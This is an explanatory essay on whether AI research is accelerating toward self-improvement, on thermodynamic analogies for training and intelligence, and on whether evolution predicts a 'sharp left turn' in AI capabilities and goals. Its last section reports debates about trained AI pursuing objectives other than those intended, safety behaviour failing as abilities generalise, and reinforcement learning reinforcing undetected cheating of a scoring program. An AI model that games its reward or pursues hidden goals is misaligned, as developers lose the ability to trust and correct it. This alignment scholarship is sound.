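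Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right about the cause. Progress comes from both better software and more computation, so doubling its pace through software alone requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Effective labor must increase by more than that, because finding better software also takes experiments, and good ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. She arrives at roughly a tenfold increase in effective labor, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

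Even these numbers don't determine $r$. If labor has grown tenfold and software improves 2.5 times as fast, the equation requires

$$2.5 = \frac{10^{\lambda}}{m^{\beta}}$$

where $m$ is the factor by which software quality has grown in the meantime. Take $\lambda = 1$, so that $m^{\beta} = 4$. Then $r$ is 0.5 if software quality has doubled, 1 if it has quadrupled and 2 if it has grown sixteenfold. Eth and Davidson's rough figures for a normal year are fourfold if only efficiency counts and sixteenfold if new abilities count too. The same speed-up therefore fits a loop that fizzles and one that explodes, depending on how someone measures quality.

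Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first stage. They also rule out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel any gain from extra labor, because progress sped up even though computing power grew no faster than before. But computing power could become the limit later, and Davidson thinks the outcome "still could go either way".

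### A date for infinity

Some forecasts extrapolate the curve without considering the stages. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, in which research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. An older forecast shows how such extrapolation can fail.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over roughly two thousand years:

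$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $t$ is the year, and the population becomes infinite on the date in the title. This curve solves the equation for AI software above, with $N$ in place of $A$ and $\lambda - \beta$ equal to about 1, so the population's percentage growth rate is roughly proportional to its size.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
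|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The date passed three weeks ago, with a little over 8 billion people alive. But the formula stayed accurate for a surprisingly long time. It gives 5.8 billion for 1995, almost exactly the actual figure, even though the cause of the acceleration had disappeared about thirty years earlier. For most of history, better technology and more food had allowed more children to survive, and larger populations had produced more technology. Women had about five children each on average in the 1960s but only about 2.3 by 2020, although the world was much richer and better fed. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and fell to about 1 percent, while the formula required more than 14 percent by 2020. Growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families, not because they ran out of food or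 space, and greater wealth no longer led to faster population growth.

The corresponding link in the model of AI research is the assumption that $L$ grows with $A$. This holds only while companies use their better software for more research. They could sell the computing time to customers instead, or governments could restrict its use. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might slow research when it seems too fast and speed it up when it seems too slow, which would keep growth close to exponential.

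The past few years of AI data don't single out a hyperbolic curve like von Foerster's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves, including a hyperbolic one, on four measures of AI progress. On three of them, two straight lines with a break between them predicted best, and the break came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models. On the fourth, a test in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line was enough.

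## What does thermodynamics tell us about intelligence?

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the laws of thermodynamics apply directly to the machines that run AI. Researchers also use the mathematics of heat to describe how neural networks train. Some writers go much further and argue that thermodynamics explains what intelligence is for, or that the universe favors more of it. The words "energy", "temperature" and "entropy" refer to different things in each of these claims, so evidence for one claim doesn't support the others.

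### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and after a reset to 0 it has only one. Its entropy has fallen by $k \ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must receive at least this much heat:

$$E = kT \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules at room temperature}$$

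Current chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound. According to the chip company NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center with its Rubin chips, now in full production, can perform $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ 4-bit operations per second in training. That is $7.1 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per operation, or about 25 million times the bound for one bit.

This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation involves many bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that even a highly optimized chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, the data center uses 8,000 to 800,000 times the minimum. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives a typical factor of 100,000 for logic gates, which is within this range.

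Conventional chips cannot get close to the bound. At such low energies, thermal fluctuations would keep flipping the bits, so a reliable switch needs roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy. Charging the wires between transistors takes energy too. Ho and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. The Rubin data center performs $1.4 \times 10^{13}$, which leaves room for a 340-fold improvement. Some of the gap is due to cooling and other equipment, since the 100 megawatts supply the whole site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year. At that rate it would reach the ceiling in about 17 years, or between 12 and 22 given the uncertainty in the ceiling.

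*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach Landauer's bound only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time must use more energy. But the bound applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backward, could in principle use less. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computers out of their estimate.

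Landauer's bound matters in the long run for how much energy computation takes, but it sets no known limit on intelligence, because nobody knows how few bits a computer must erase to prove a theorem or plan a trip. Better software can also do the same task with fewer operations.

The bound also doesn't explain why each additional unit of computation improves a language model less than the last. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the computation used. The improvement from one more joule then falls as $C^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a model trained with ten times the computation gains about one-eleventh as much from the next joule. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) attributes these diminishing returns mainly to algorithms and engineering losses, because current hardware uses far more energy than the thermodynamic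 minimum.

Heat and temperature mean the same thing in a data center as in a steam engine, and engineers measure them directly, so none of this relies on an analogy.

### Noise as temperature

Training has a temperature only in a mathematical sense. A program that trains a large network usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples rather than all the data, so each step contains a random error. These errors jostle the weights much as water molecules jostle a grain of pollen.

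The simplest case is a single weight $w$ at the bottom of a valley, with loss $L = \frac{1}{2}aw^2$. The number $a$ is the curvature, which is large if the valley is steep. The true gradient is $aw$. With a batch of $B$ examples, the program's estimate is off by a random error with variance $s^2/B$. At learning rate $\eta$ (the length of the step), each update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(aw + \text{error})$$

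The gradient pulls the weight toward zero and the errors push it away. Eventually the two effects balance, and the variance $v$ of the weight stops changing:

$$v = (1 - \eta a)^2\, v + \frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B}$$

For small steps, this gives $v \approx \eta s^2/(2aB)$. If the errors follow a bell curve, so does the weight, and its distribution is

$$P(w) \propto e^{-L(w)/T}, \qquad T = \frac{\eta s^2}{2B}$$

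This is the distribution that physicists use for a magnet, with loss in place of energy. Doubling the learning rate doubles the temperature, and doubling the batch size halves it.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) works out the case of many weights. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and stays the same throughout the region the weights move through, that the steps are small, and that the loss near the minimum is shaped like a bowl. The weights then settle into a bell-shaped distribution around the minimum. This distribution has a single temperature only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise variance is 100 times as large along one weight as along another, the first weight is 100 times as hot. A gas in equilibrium can't have such a temperature difference, because collisions would even it out.

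In real networks the noise is uneven, and it changes as the weights move. Mandt and colleagues also warn that their assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still approaching a minimum. Training of large language models usually ends before the weights reach equilibrium.

Some of the theory's predictions hold anyway. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) described the strength of the noise with a single number, approximately $\eta N/B$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and appears because they used the total loss instead of the average. They reasoned that moderate noise helps a network because it drives the weights out of narrow valleys, which tend to give worse results on new data. If so, there should be a best batch size, and it should grow in proportion to both the learning rate and the amount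 of data.

They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over a hundredfold range, and to the number of training examples above about 20,000. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) confirmed with careful tuning that small or moderately large batches can do substantially better on new data than very large ones, even when the very large batches reach a lower training loss.

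These results show that the amount of noise matters, but not that it acts as a temperature. Smith and Le derive their rule without assuming equilibrium or even noise. In an appendix, they say their noise scale would be proportional to a true temperature only if the noise were constant and equal in all directions. Researchers can make this approximately true by changing the training method. *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (2018) does so by rescaling each step, and finds that under certain conditions the temperature near a minimum is about $\eta N/(2B)$.

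### Laws of training

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss as a river valley, where the weights bounce quickly between steep walls while drifting slowly downstream. The bouncing can be close to equilibrium even though the drift is not, so the analysis doesn't require the whole network to be in equilibrium. In the calculation above, the average extra loss from bouncing is $T/2$, whatever the curvature. Physicists call this equipartition, and it is also why a stiff spring and a soft one hold the same average energy at a given temperature.

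The final loss should therefore rise linearly with the final learning rate, $\eta$. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to various final values over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps. For the larger values of $\eta$, the loss followed the line $3.145 + 110\,\eta$. From the slope, they estimate that only about 4 percent of the directions in which the weights can move are steep.

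The line would put the lowest loss at a learning rate of zero, but the loss was actually lowest at about 0.00005 and rose again below that. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate fell too quickly for the weights to keep up. The learning rate sets both the temperature and how fast the weights can respond, so lowering it to cool the network also slows the network down, which a thermostat does not do to a gas. Liu and colleagues derive the best way to lower the learning rate in a simplified model, and simulations of that model match the result. For real language models, their evidence is that the resulting schedule resembles others that researchers had already found to work well.

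*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) extends the analogy to the ideal gas law, $pV = RT$. It covers networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. Random steps tend to make the weights larger, while weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks them slightly at each step. Weight decay therefore acts as pressure, and half the squared length of the weight vector acts as volume. These quantities obey the gas law exactly when the noise is equal in all directions.

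To test the theory, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network with 43,692 weights for a million steps at each of many settings. The size of the weights closely followed the prediction except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. They also tested a Maxwell relation, a thermodynamic identity that connects changes in entropy to changes in the other quantities. Here entropy measures how widely the weights spread. For a network with $d$ weights, learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the relation is

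$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln \eta} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial \ln \lambda} = \frac{d-1}{2}$$

It held to within about 3 percent.

The measurement is impressive, but it isn't evidence for thermodynamics, because the relation follows from the network's design alone. If you multiply every weight by $c$, multiply the learning rate by $c^2$ and divide the weight decay by $c^2$, you get the same training run with weights $c$ times larger and entropy higher by $(d-1)\ln c$. This is enough to derive the equation, however uneven the noise is.

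The noise in the real network was uneven, so Sadrtdinov and colleagues had to replace the loss with another function that plays the role of energy. Nobody has a general formula for that function, so they could carry out only two of their four planned tests. With strong weight decay, raising the learning rate sometimes even lowered the temperature.

| In physics | In training | What researchers have measured |
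|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss | Loss is easy to measure, but it acts as energy only if the noise is even |
| Temperature | Learning rate and strength of the noise | Both are measurable, but there may be no single temperature |
| Entropy | Spread of the weights | Estimates for small networks |
| Pressure and volume | Weight decay and size of the weights | Both, in networks of the type described above |
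| Conservation of energy | None | Loss disappears without going anywhere |

The last row shows an important difference. Liu and colleagues compare the first law of thermodynamics to the way the loss divides into a part from the drift and a part from the bouncing. But the first law also implies that energy lost in one place turns up in another, and training has no equivalent.

### Free energy without joules

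The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a principle that is meant to cover brains, cells and possibly much else. A living thing survives only if it stays within a narrow range of states, such as a body temperature near 37 °C. Friston argues that anything that does this behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(s, x)\big] - H(q)$$

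Here $s$ is what the system senses and $x$ is the hidden cause, such as a predator behind a rustling bush. The probabilities $p$ are a model of how causes produce sensations, $q$ represents the system's beliefs about the cause, and $H(q)$ is the entropy of those beliefs. The formula has the same form as free energy in physics, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. But $F$ measures information, not energy. It is low when the model predicts the sensations well.

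The free energy principle applies to systems with a Markov blanket, a boundary that carries all the influence between inside and outside, as a membrane roughly does for a cell. Its strongest form is a theorem that, given a blanket and certain other conditions, the inside of the system changes as though it were updating beliefs about the outside. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai gave a counterexample to the original version and showed that important steps required unstated assumptions, though they added that the general ideas may still be worth pursuing.

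Even if the free energy principle is a correct theorem, it would be hard to test against nature. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that Friston regards the principle as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. His supporters often compare it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive how objects move. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) argues that this comparison is too generous, because the free energy principle only gives an interpretation of how a system already moves.

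Papers disagree about which systems the free energy principle covers. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes its conditions as fairly restrictive and points out that X-rays violate the Markov blanket condition because they reach neurons without passing through the senses. Defenders have responded by loosening the definition of a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) argues that essentially all systems with enough dimensions have a blanket in the appropriate sense, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) allows blankets that move, so that even a flame can have one. This makes the principle apply more widely, but if it describes a flame as well as a brain, it can't tell us what makes the brain intelligent.

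In some AI networks, $F$ does have a measurable counterpart, because engineers chose to train them by minimizing it. That choice explains why these networks minimize free energy, but it gives no reason to expect other AI systems to minimize it or become more capable.

### Keeping options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behavior results from a force toward states with more possible futures:

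$$F = T_c \nabla S_c(x, \tau)$$

$S_c$ is the entropy of the paths that a system in state $x$ could take over the next $\tau$ seconds, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. In the simulations, a cart moved so as to keep a pole balanced upright, since an upright pole can follow more paths than a fallen one. Other simulated systems appeared to use tools or cooperate. The idea is attractive because nobody had given these systems a goal. It also fits the fact that many goals are easier to reach with more options, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes of AI systems.

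However, the modelers added the force to the simulation. A real pole on an unpowered cart falls over, as ordinary mechanics predicts. The behavior also depends on how the modelers count possible futures. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), the theory assigns equal probability to all available paths, as if nothing else were known about what the system will do.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, found a more basic problem. Suppose a system moves in discrete steps and receives random kicks that are equally unpredictable wherever it is. The entropy of its future path is then the sum of the entropies of the kicks. This sum is the same from every starting point, so the force is zero. In continuous time, the force depends on a term that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify.

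Someone could build an AI system that keeps as many future options open as possible, but this rule doesn't specify what the options are for. A chess player who only wanted to keep as many moves available as possible would avoid giving checkmate, because it ends the game. Nobody has measured a causal entropic force in a trained network, and the modeler has to choose both the force's strength, $T_c$, and its time horizon, $\tau$.

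### Does the universe favor intelligence?

The physicist Jeremy England has suggested that matter can become adapted to a source of energy without natural selection. His starting point is a well-established result about small systems that exchange heat with their surroundings:

$$\frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{reversed path})} = e^{Q/kT}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat released along the path. If a change releases $10\,kT$ of heat, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. A group of molecules under a flickering light might therefore absorb energy, rearrange itself, release the energy as heat and get stuck in the new arrangement. Over time, these changes could build up arrangements that formed because they absorbed the light well. Physicists can test this in simple driven systems, where they can measure heat and work.

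The equation compares a change with its reverse, not with a different future, so it can't show that a future that releases more heat is more likely. A book on a shelf would release a lot of heat if it burned, yet it can sit there for centuries.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. Its founders rely on the stronger claim. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They present life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this tendency, and they want people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the tendency. "Beff Jezos" is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*,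 founded the thermal computing startup Extropic.

The most plausible part of the argument depends little on thermodynamics. Intelligent organisms and organizations are often better at finding resources, and those that find more often grow at the expense of others. Jezos and bayeslord also argue that central regulators understand complex economies too poorly to control them, and that experimentation and competition do better. Evidence from biology and economics can support or undermine these claims.

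Thermodynamics adds very little to our understanding of intelligence. The second law holds whether intelligent life spreads or dies out. Heat is also a poor measure of intelligence. If chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, a five-year-old chip gives off more than five times as much heat as a new one for the same computation, but is no more intelligent. Jezos and bayeslord also describe consciousness as a "simple phase transition" that more scale can achieve, but they name no measurable order parameter. They say we needn't worry about highly intelligent AI without consciousness because it would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage, but nothing in England's equation refers to consciousness.

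Even a real physical tendency would not by itself give anyone a reason to help it along. A reader who commented on the essay imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Jezos and bayeslord ask people to accelerate the process and object to those who would slow it down, which makes sense only if people can affect its speed. This conflicts with the answer, sometimes given by defenders of e/acc, that resisting the universe is pointless. If people can change the pace, whether a faster one would be good depends on what it would do to them, which thermodynamics does not measure.

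## Is evolution a good guide to how AI will turn out?

Evolution has produced minds, which no magnet or reactor has done. It worked through small changes and repeated selection, which seems much like training, and it didn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Writers on AI draw two forecasts from this history. The first is that AI's abilities might pull far ahead in a short time, because human abilities pulled far ahead of other animals' that way. The second is that training might produce minds that want something other than what it selected for, because evolution selected our ancestors for how well they reproduced, yet people use contraception.

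Nate Soares makes both forecasts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). (An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend.) He expects that some AI will start to generalize so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats, much as people reached the moon although evolution never selected for skill at rocket engineering. He predicts that its abilities will then leap ahead, while whatever made it safe and obedient in training will stop working. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Either half of the prediction could come true without the other, and the two halves rest on different facts about evolution.

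### Why human abilities leapt ahead

Soares points out that evolution is our only real example of a process that developed general intelligence, and that the abilities it produced rose sharply with humans. With machines, humans can fly far faster and higher than any other animal and carry far more weight. He thinks this happened because the same lessons about how to think accurately can be learned from many different tasks, so a system that improves enough on some of them becomes good at nearly all. He doesn't think an AI would have to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

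Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and selection changes the species' genes very slightly each generation. Human culture let people pass some of what they learned to the next generation.

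Pope gives a rough calculation of how much this mattered. If a brain makes two small updates per second for a 20-year generation, it makes about 1.2 billion of them while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, that is still more than 100,000 updates per generation. Brains had been learning quickly for a very long time, but what they learned was lost until culture began to preserve some of it.

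The calculation rests on a guess that one update in a brain is equivalent to at least one generation of selection, but selection is slow. In the simplest model, if carriers of a gene have 1 percent more offspring than noncarriers, the ratio of carriers to noncarriers grows by 1 percent per generation. The gene then needs about 920 generations, or more than 18,000 years, to spread from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent.

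AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of dividing it among millions of short-lived learners as evolution does, and the network's weights retain what it learns at each step. Researchers have tried methods with a fast learning process inside a slower one. Pope cites one that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner process as in the outer one, far below the billionfold ratio for evolution. He also cites later work that got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that inner computation.

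Developers do often train a new model from scratch and so throw away the computation that went into the old one. Pope thinks this wastes little, because each new model uses so much more. For example, if every model uses ten times the computation of the one before, all its predecessors together used

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \dots = \frac{1}{9}$$

of what the new one uses. Reusing all of it perfectly would add 11 percent.

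If Pope is right, he has found a critical disanalogy in Bartha's sense. He illustrates the consequence with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the "insane space clowns" who run the company use armed landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers still have to keep their fuel tanks from catching fire, but they can't learn how from EVO-Inc.'s accidents.

### Could AI research play the part of culture?

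Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress. He says it could happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. But he expects neither to put as much wasted learning to use as culture did.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, answers that these are close counterparts of culture. People also work out better ways to teach each other and prepare special material for teaching their children. If AI systems could do the work of human researchers, but faster and in many copies, he sees no reason why progress would not speed up by orders of magnitude. They would probably take over the work gradually, but a transition of a few years would still be abrupt compared with the millennia of agriculture or the centuries of industry.

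The possibility that AI research could accelerate itself is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but evolution provides little evidence for it. How far the acceleration can go depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which economists estimate from data on software. The human example shows that accumulating knowledge can be enormously powerful for a species that could hardly do it before, but AI developers already have libraries, journals and the internet.

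Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, objects that the human leap did not end when culture began. People are still transforming the world by generating ideas, selecting the ones that work and building on them without limit. He expects a similar change, perhaps over a couple of years, when AI can do all three in any field. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and uses humans only as proof that such a process is possible.

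Mowshowitz also argues that the sudden leap in human history must be evidence for a sudden leap in AI. If civilization had instead developed steadily over millions of years, he reasons, everyone would count that history as evidence against one.

Pope replied in terms of Bayesian probability. Let $G$ be the claim that learning systems have a general tendency to leap ahead, and suppose that the human leap was certain to happen if $G$ is true. How much the leap supports $G$ then depends on how likely it was if $G$ is false. Someone who starts out 20 percent confident in $G$ should become 83 percent confident if that likelihood was 5 percent, but only 33 percent confident if it was 50 percent. Pope thinks that once brains could pass on knowledge, a leap was nearly inevitable with or without a general tendency, so confidence stays at about 20 percent. He regards Mowshowitz's slow history as close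 to impossible, so he learns almost nothing from its absence.

Both sides reason correctly, but they disagree about whether culture alone explains the leap or a general tendency is also needed.

### How well do we understand the human leap?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone knows enough to say this. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes. The young imitate their parents, inherit helpful microbes from them, and grow up in surroundings that earlier generations altered, such as the ponds behind beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of the neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which could help with imitation. If our ancestors could already copy one another, it is odd that such a large gain from copying was still available.

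One reader answered that imitation passes on what to do but not why it works, so knowledge doesn't build up across generations. That may well be right, in which case the leap came from something more specific than knowledge surviving death, perhaps complex speech.

Kulveit lists other possible causes of the leap in human abilities. Cooking with fire reduced the energy people spent on digestion. Specialization and trade let groups do what individuals could not. Culture may also have become a second evolutionary process once each idea or custom was copied more than once on average, a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. He imagines a world in which repeating a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell that gives our ancestors a 50 percent advantage. They might have been easily able to pass the string on but never have come across it. If human history was at all like that, leaps depend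 on chance discoveries, and a leap in AI is harder to rule out.

Studying modern humans can't easily settle the question, because thousands of generations have since adapted to life with culture. Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but this could be a result of the leap rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are more loyal than wolves, but nobody thinks chihuahuas came about because their ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty.

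Kulveit's objection weakens Pope's claim of "no evidence" more than Mowshowitz's does, because that claim depends on being nearly certain about what caused the leap in humans. But the objection doesn't save Soares's argument, because we can't check whether AI shares that cause without knowing what it was.

Kulveit also questions whether AI has escaped the bottleneck. GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, retained nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user who had explained a new idea to it would have to explain it again. Companies can train later models on records of such conversations, but the copy people were using did not learn from them.

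Models that reason at length may write many pages about a problem before training changes any of their weights, which looks more like a lifetime of learning between two steps of evolution. A reader of Pope's essay suggested this as a reason to take the comparison with evolution more seriously. Another replied that training can act on what the model wrote, whereas evolution can't put what an animal saw into the genes of its offspring. The model also keeps its weights after each problem, so it doesn't have to start again like a newborn.

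The table compares the causes that Pope and his critics discuss with three processes that shape AI: training on examples, reinforcement learning (in which a program scores what the model does), and the choices companies and customers make among finished products.

| Possible cause of the human leap | Training on examples | Reinforcement learning | Selection among products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most learning disappears each generation | No, the weights keep it | No, the weights keep it | In part: new models often start afresh, but companies keep data, code and methods |
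| Much faster learning inside a slow process | No | In part: long reasoning between updates | Yes, a whole training run precedes each choice |
| Learners start to build on each other's work | No | Not by itself | Yes, if each model helps to make the next |

### Selected for one thing, wanting another

The argument about goals starts from inclusive genetic fitness, the measure biologists use for an organism's success. It is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, both directly and by helping relatives. According to Soares, our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, not to increase their fitness, and they couldn't have understood a justification in terms of fitness. Humans can understand it but haven't adopted fitness as a goal, since they invented condoms and would fight to keep their enjoyment of food.

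Soares thinks this will happen with AI because the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. If a system is wrong about chemistry, its experiments will fail, but a system that understands chemistry and wants the wrong things won't face a similar failure.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, put the argument in general terms. Training searches for a network that scores well. That network may also search, choosing the actions that best meet some objective, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Two networks with different objectives can behave identically on every training task, and then training can't select between them. The paper used evolution and the human brain as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares relied on the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors evolved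 a taste for sugar, which is a source of energy, and we now make sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Sucralose would have been very hard to predict just from knowing what evolution selected for.

Kaj Sotala (2023) draws the opposite lesson in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that evolution selected for particular things, such as eating and having sex, and that fitness only measures how strongly it did so. Humans still eat and have sex, so if the analogy holds, AI systems should mostly do what training selected them to do. Byrnes grants that the old drives are still there but thinks Sotala understates how much has changed. He points out that people take drugs to suppress their hunger, and that men don't bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

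Another problem is deciding which part of AI corresponds to evolution. Soares compares evolution to training, but Byrnes thinks it makes more sense to compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime. The genome then corresponds to the program that runs the training, and evolution corresponds at most to the researchers' search for good settings. Pope describes ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, in which much the same learning system received different data. On this view, it is unsurprising that they want different things, and contraception is not an example of a trained mind behaving strangely in new surroundings.

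Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring. If goals depend so heavily on training data and conditions, they may change unpredictably when developers change both for each new model.

Byrnes adapts the analogy to his view by imagining a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be as evolutionarily fit as possible. She makes them dislike pain and enjoy sweet food, tests a few groups in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds video games, ice cream and hormonal birth control. Programmers similarly can choose what to reward but can't foresee everything a learner will come to want, especially if it can invent new options.

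One important difference is that Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can watch their systems and retrain them. Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, because an AI that keeps learning will meet situations the tests didn't include. He thinks continuous supervision would matter more, if people can manage it.

Showing that AI will want strange things isn't enough to show that it will be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book on this point. His approach is to control an AI's motivations and options well enough that people can safely use its work, which is a lower standard than giving it exactly the right values.

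### How training differs from selection

Pope's other main point is that training acts on behavior more directly than evolution does. Gradient descent calculates how every weight contributed to an error and adjusts them all. Evolution can't correct a young animal that is learning the wrong thing. It can only change the genes that will build later brains, based on how many offspring survive. Pope argues that an optimizer with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the people using the optimizer don't understand how the system works.

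A small calculation shows that this is a better argument for some kinds of training than for others. Suppose that a model does A with probability $p$ and otherwise does B, and that a single weight $w$ determines the probability through $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$. If developers train the model on examples of A, the loss is $-\ln p$, and one step of gradient descent changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)$$

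where $\eta$ is the length of the step. In reinforcement learning, the model tries A or B and receives a reward, $R_A$ or $R_B$. The average change is then

$$\Delta w = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(R_A - R_B)$$

Now take a population in which a share $p$ of individuals carry gene A. If carriers have $f_A$ offspring on average, others have $f_B$, and the average for everyone is $\bar f$, one generation of selection changes that share by

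$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,\frac{f_A - f_B}{\bar f}$$

The last two equations have nearly the same form, and both contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when A is rare. If the model does A once in a thousand attempts and the rewards differ by 1, training on examples changes the weight a thousand times as much as reinforcement learning does. Unlike rewards and natural selection, which can only strengthen what already occurs, examples can teach a model something it would almost never do.

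Reinforcement learning is therefore more like evolution than training on examples is. It strengthens whatever behavior scores well, much as evolution spreads whatever traits lead to more offspring. If a model cheats in a way the scoring program can't detect, reinforcement learning strengthens the cheating just as it would strengthen honest work.

Reinforcement learning still differs from evolution in two important ways. It uses the gradient to decide how to change each weight, which evolution can't do. Developers also usually apply it to a language model that has already learned a great deal about people from their writing. Evolution could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. But a language model already has a concept of honesty, for example, which developers can try to build on in training.

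Soares would answer that understanding a goal is different from having it, since humans learn about genetic fitness and carry on as before. He adds that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that a more intelligent chimpanzee would be no more willing to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. This is a fair reply to the claim that a model is safe because it answers moral questions well. But the comparison can't show how often training on top of an existing concept fails, because that never happened in evolution.

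### Did evolution fail?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks that evolution succeeded in aligning humans, contrary to the usual story. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence regularly made species lose interest in reproducing, we might also expect to find the ruins of civilizations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out, but nobody has found any. Cannell doesn't think it matters that people don't consciously pursue fitness, because evolution used many overlapping drives and the combination worked.

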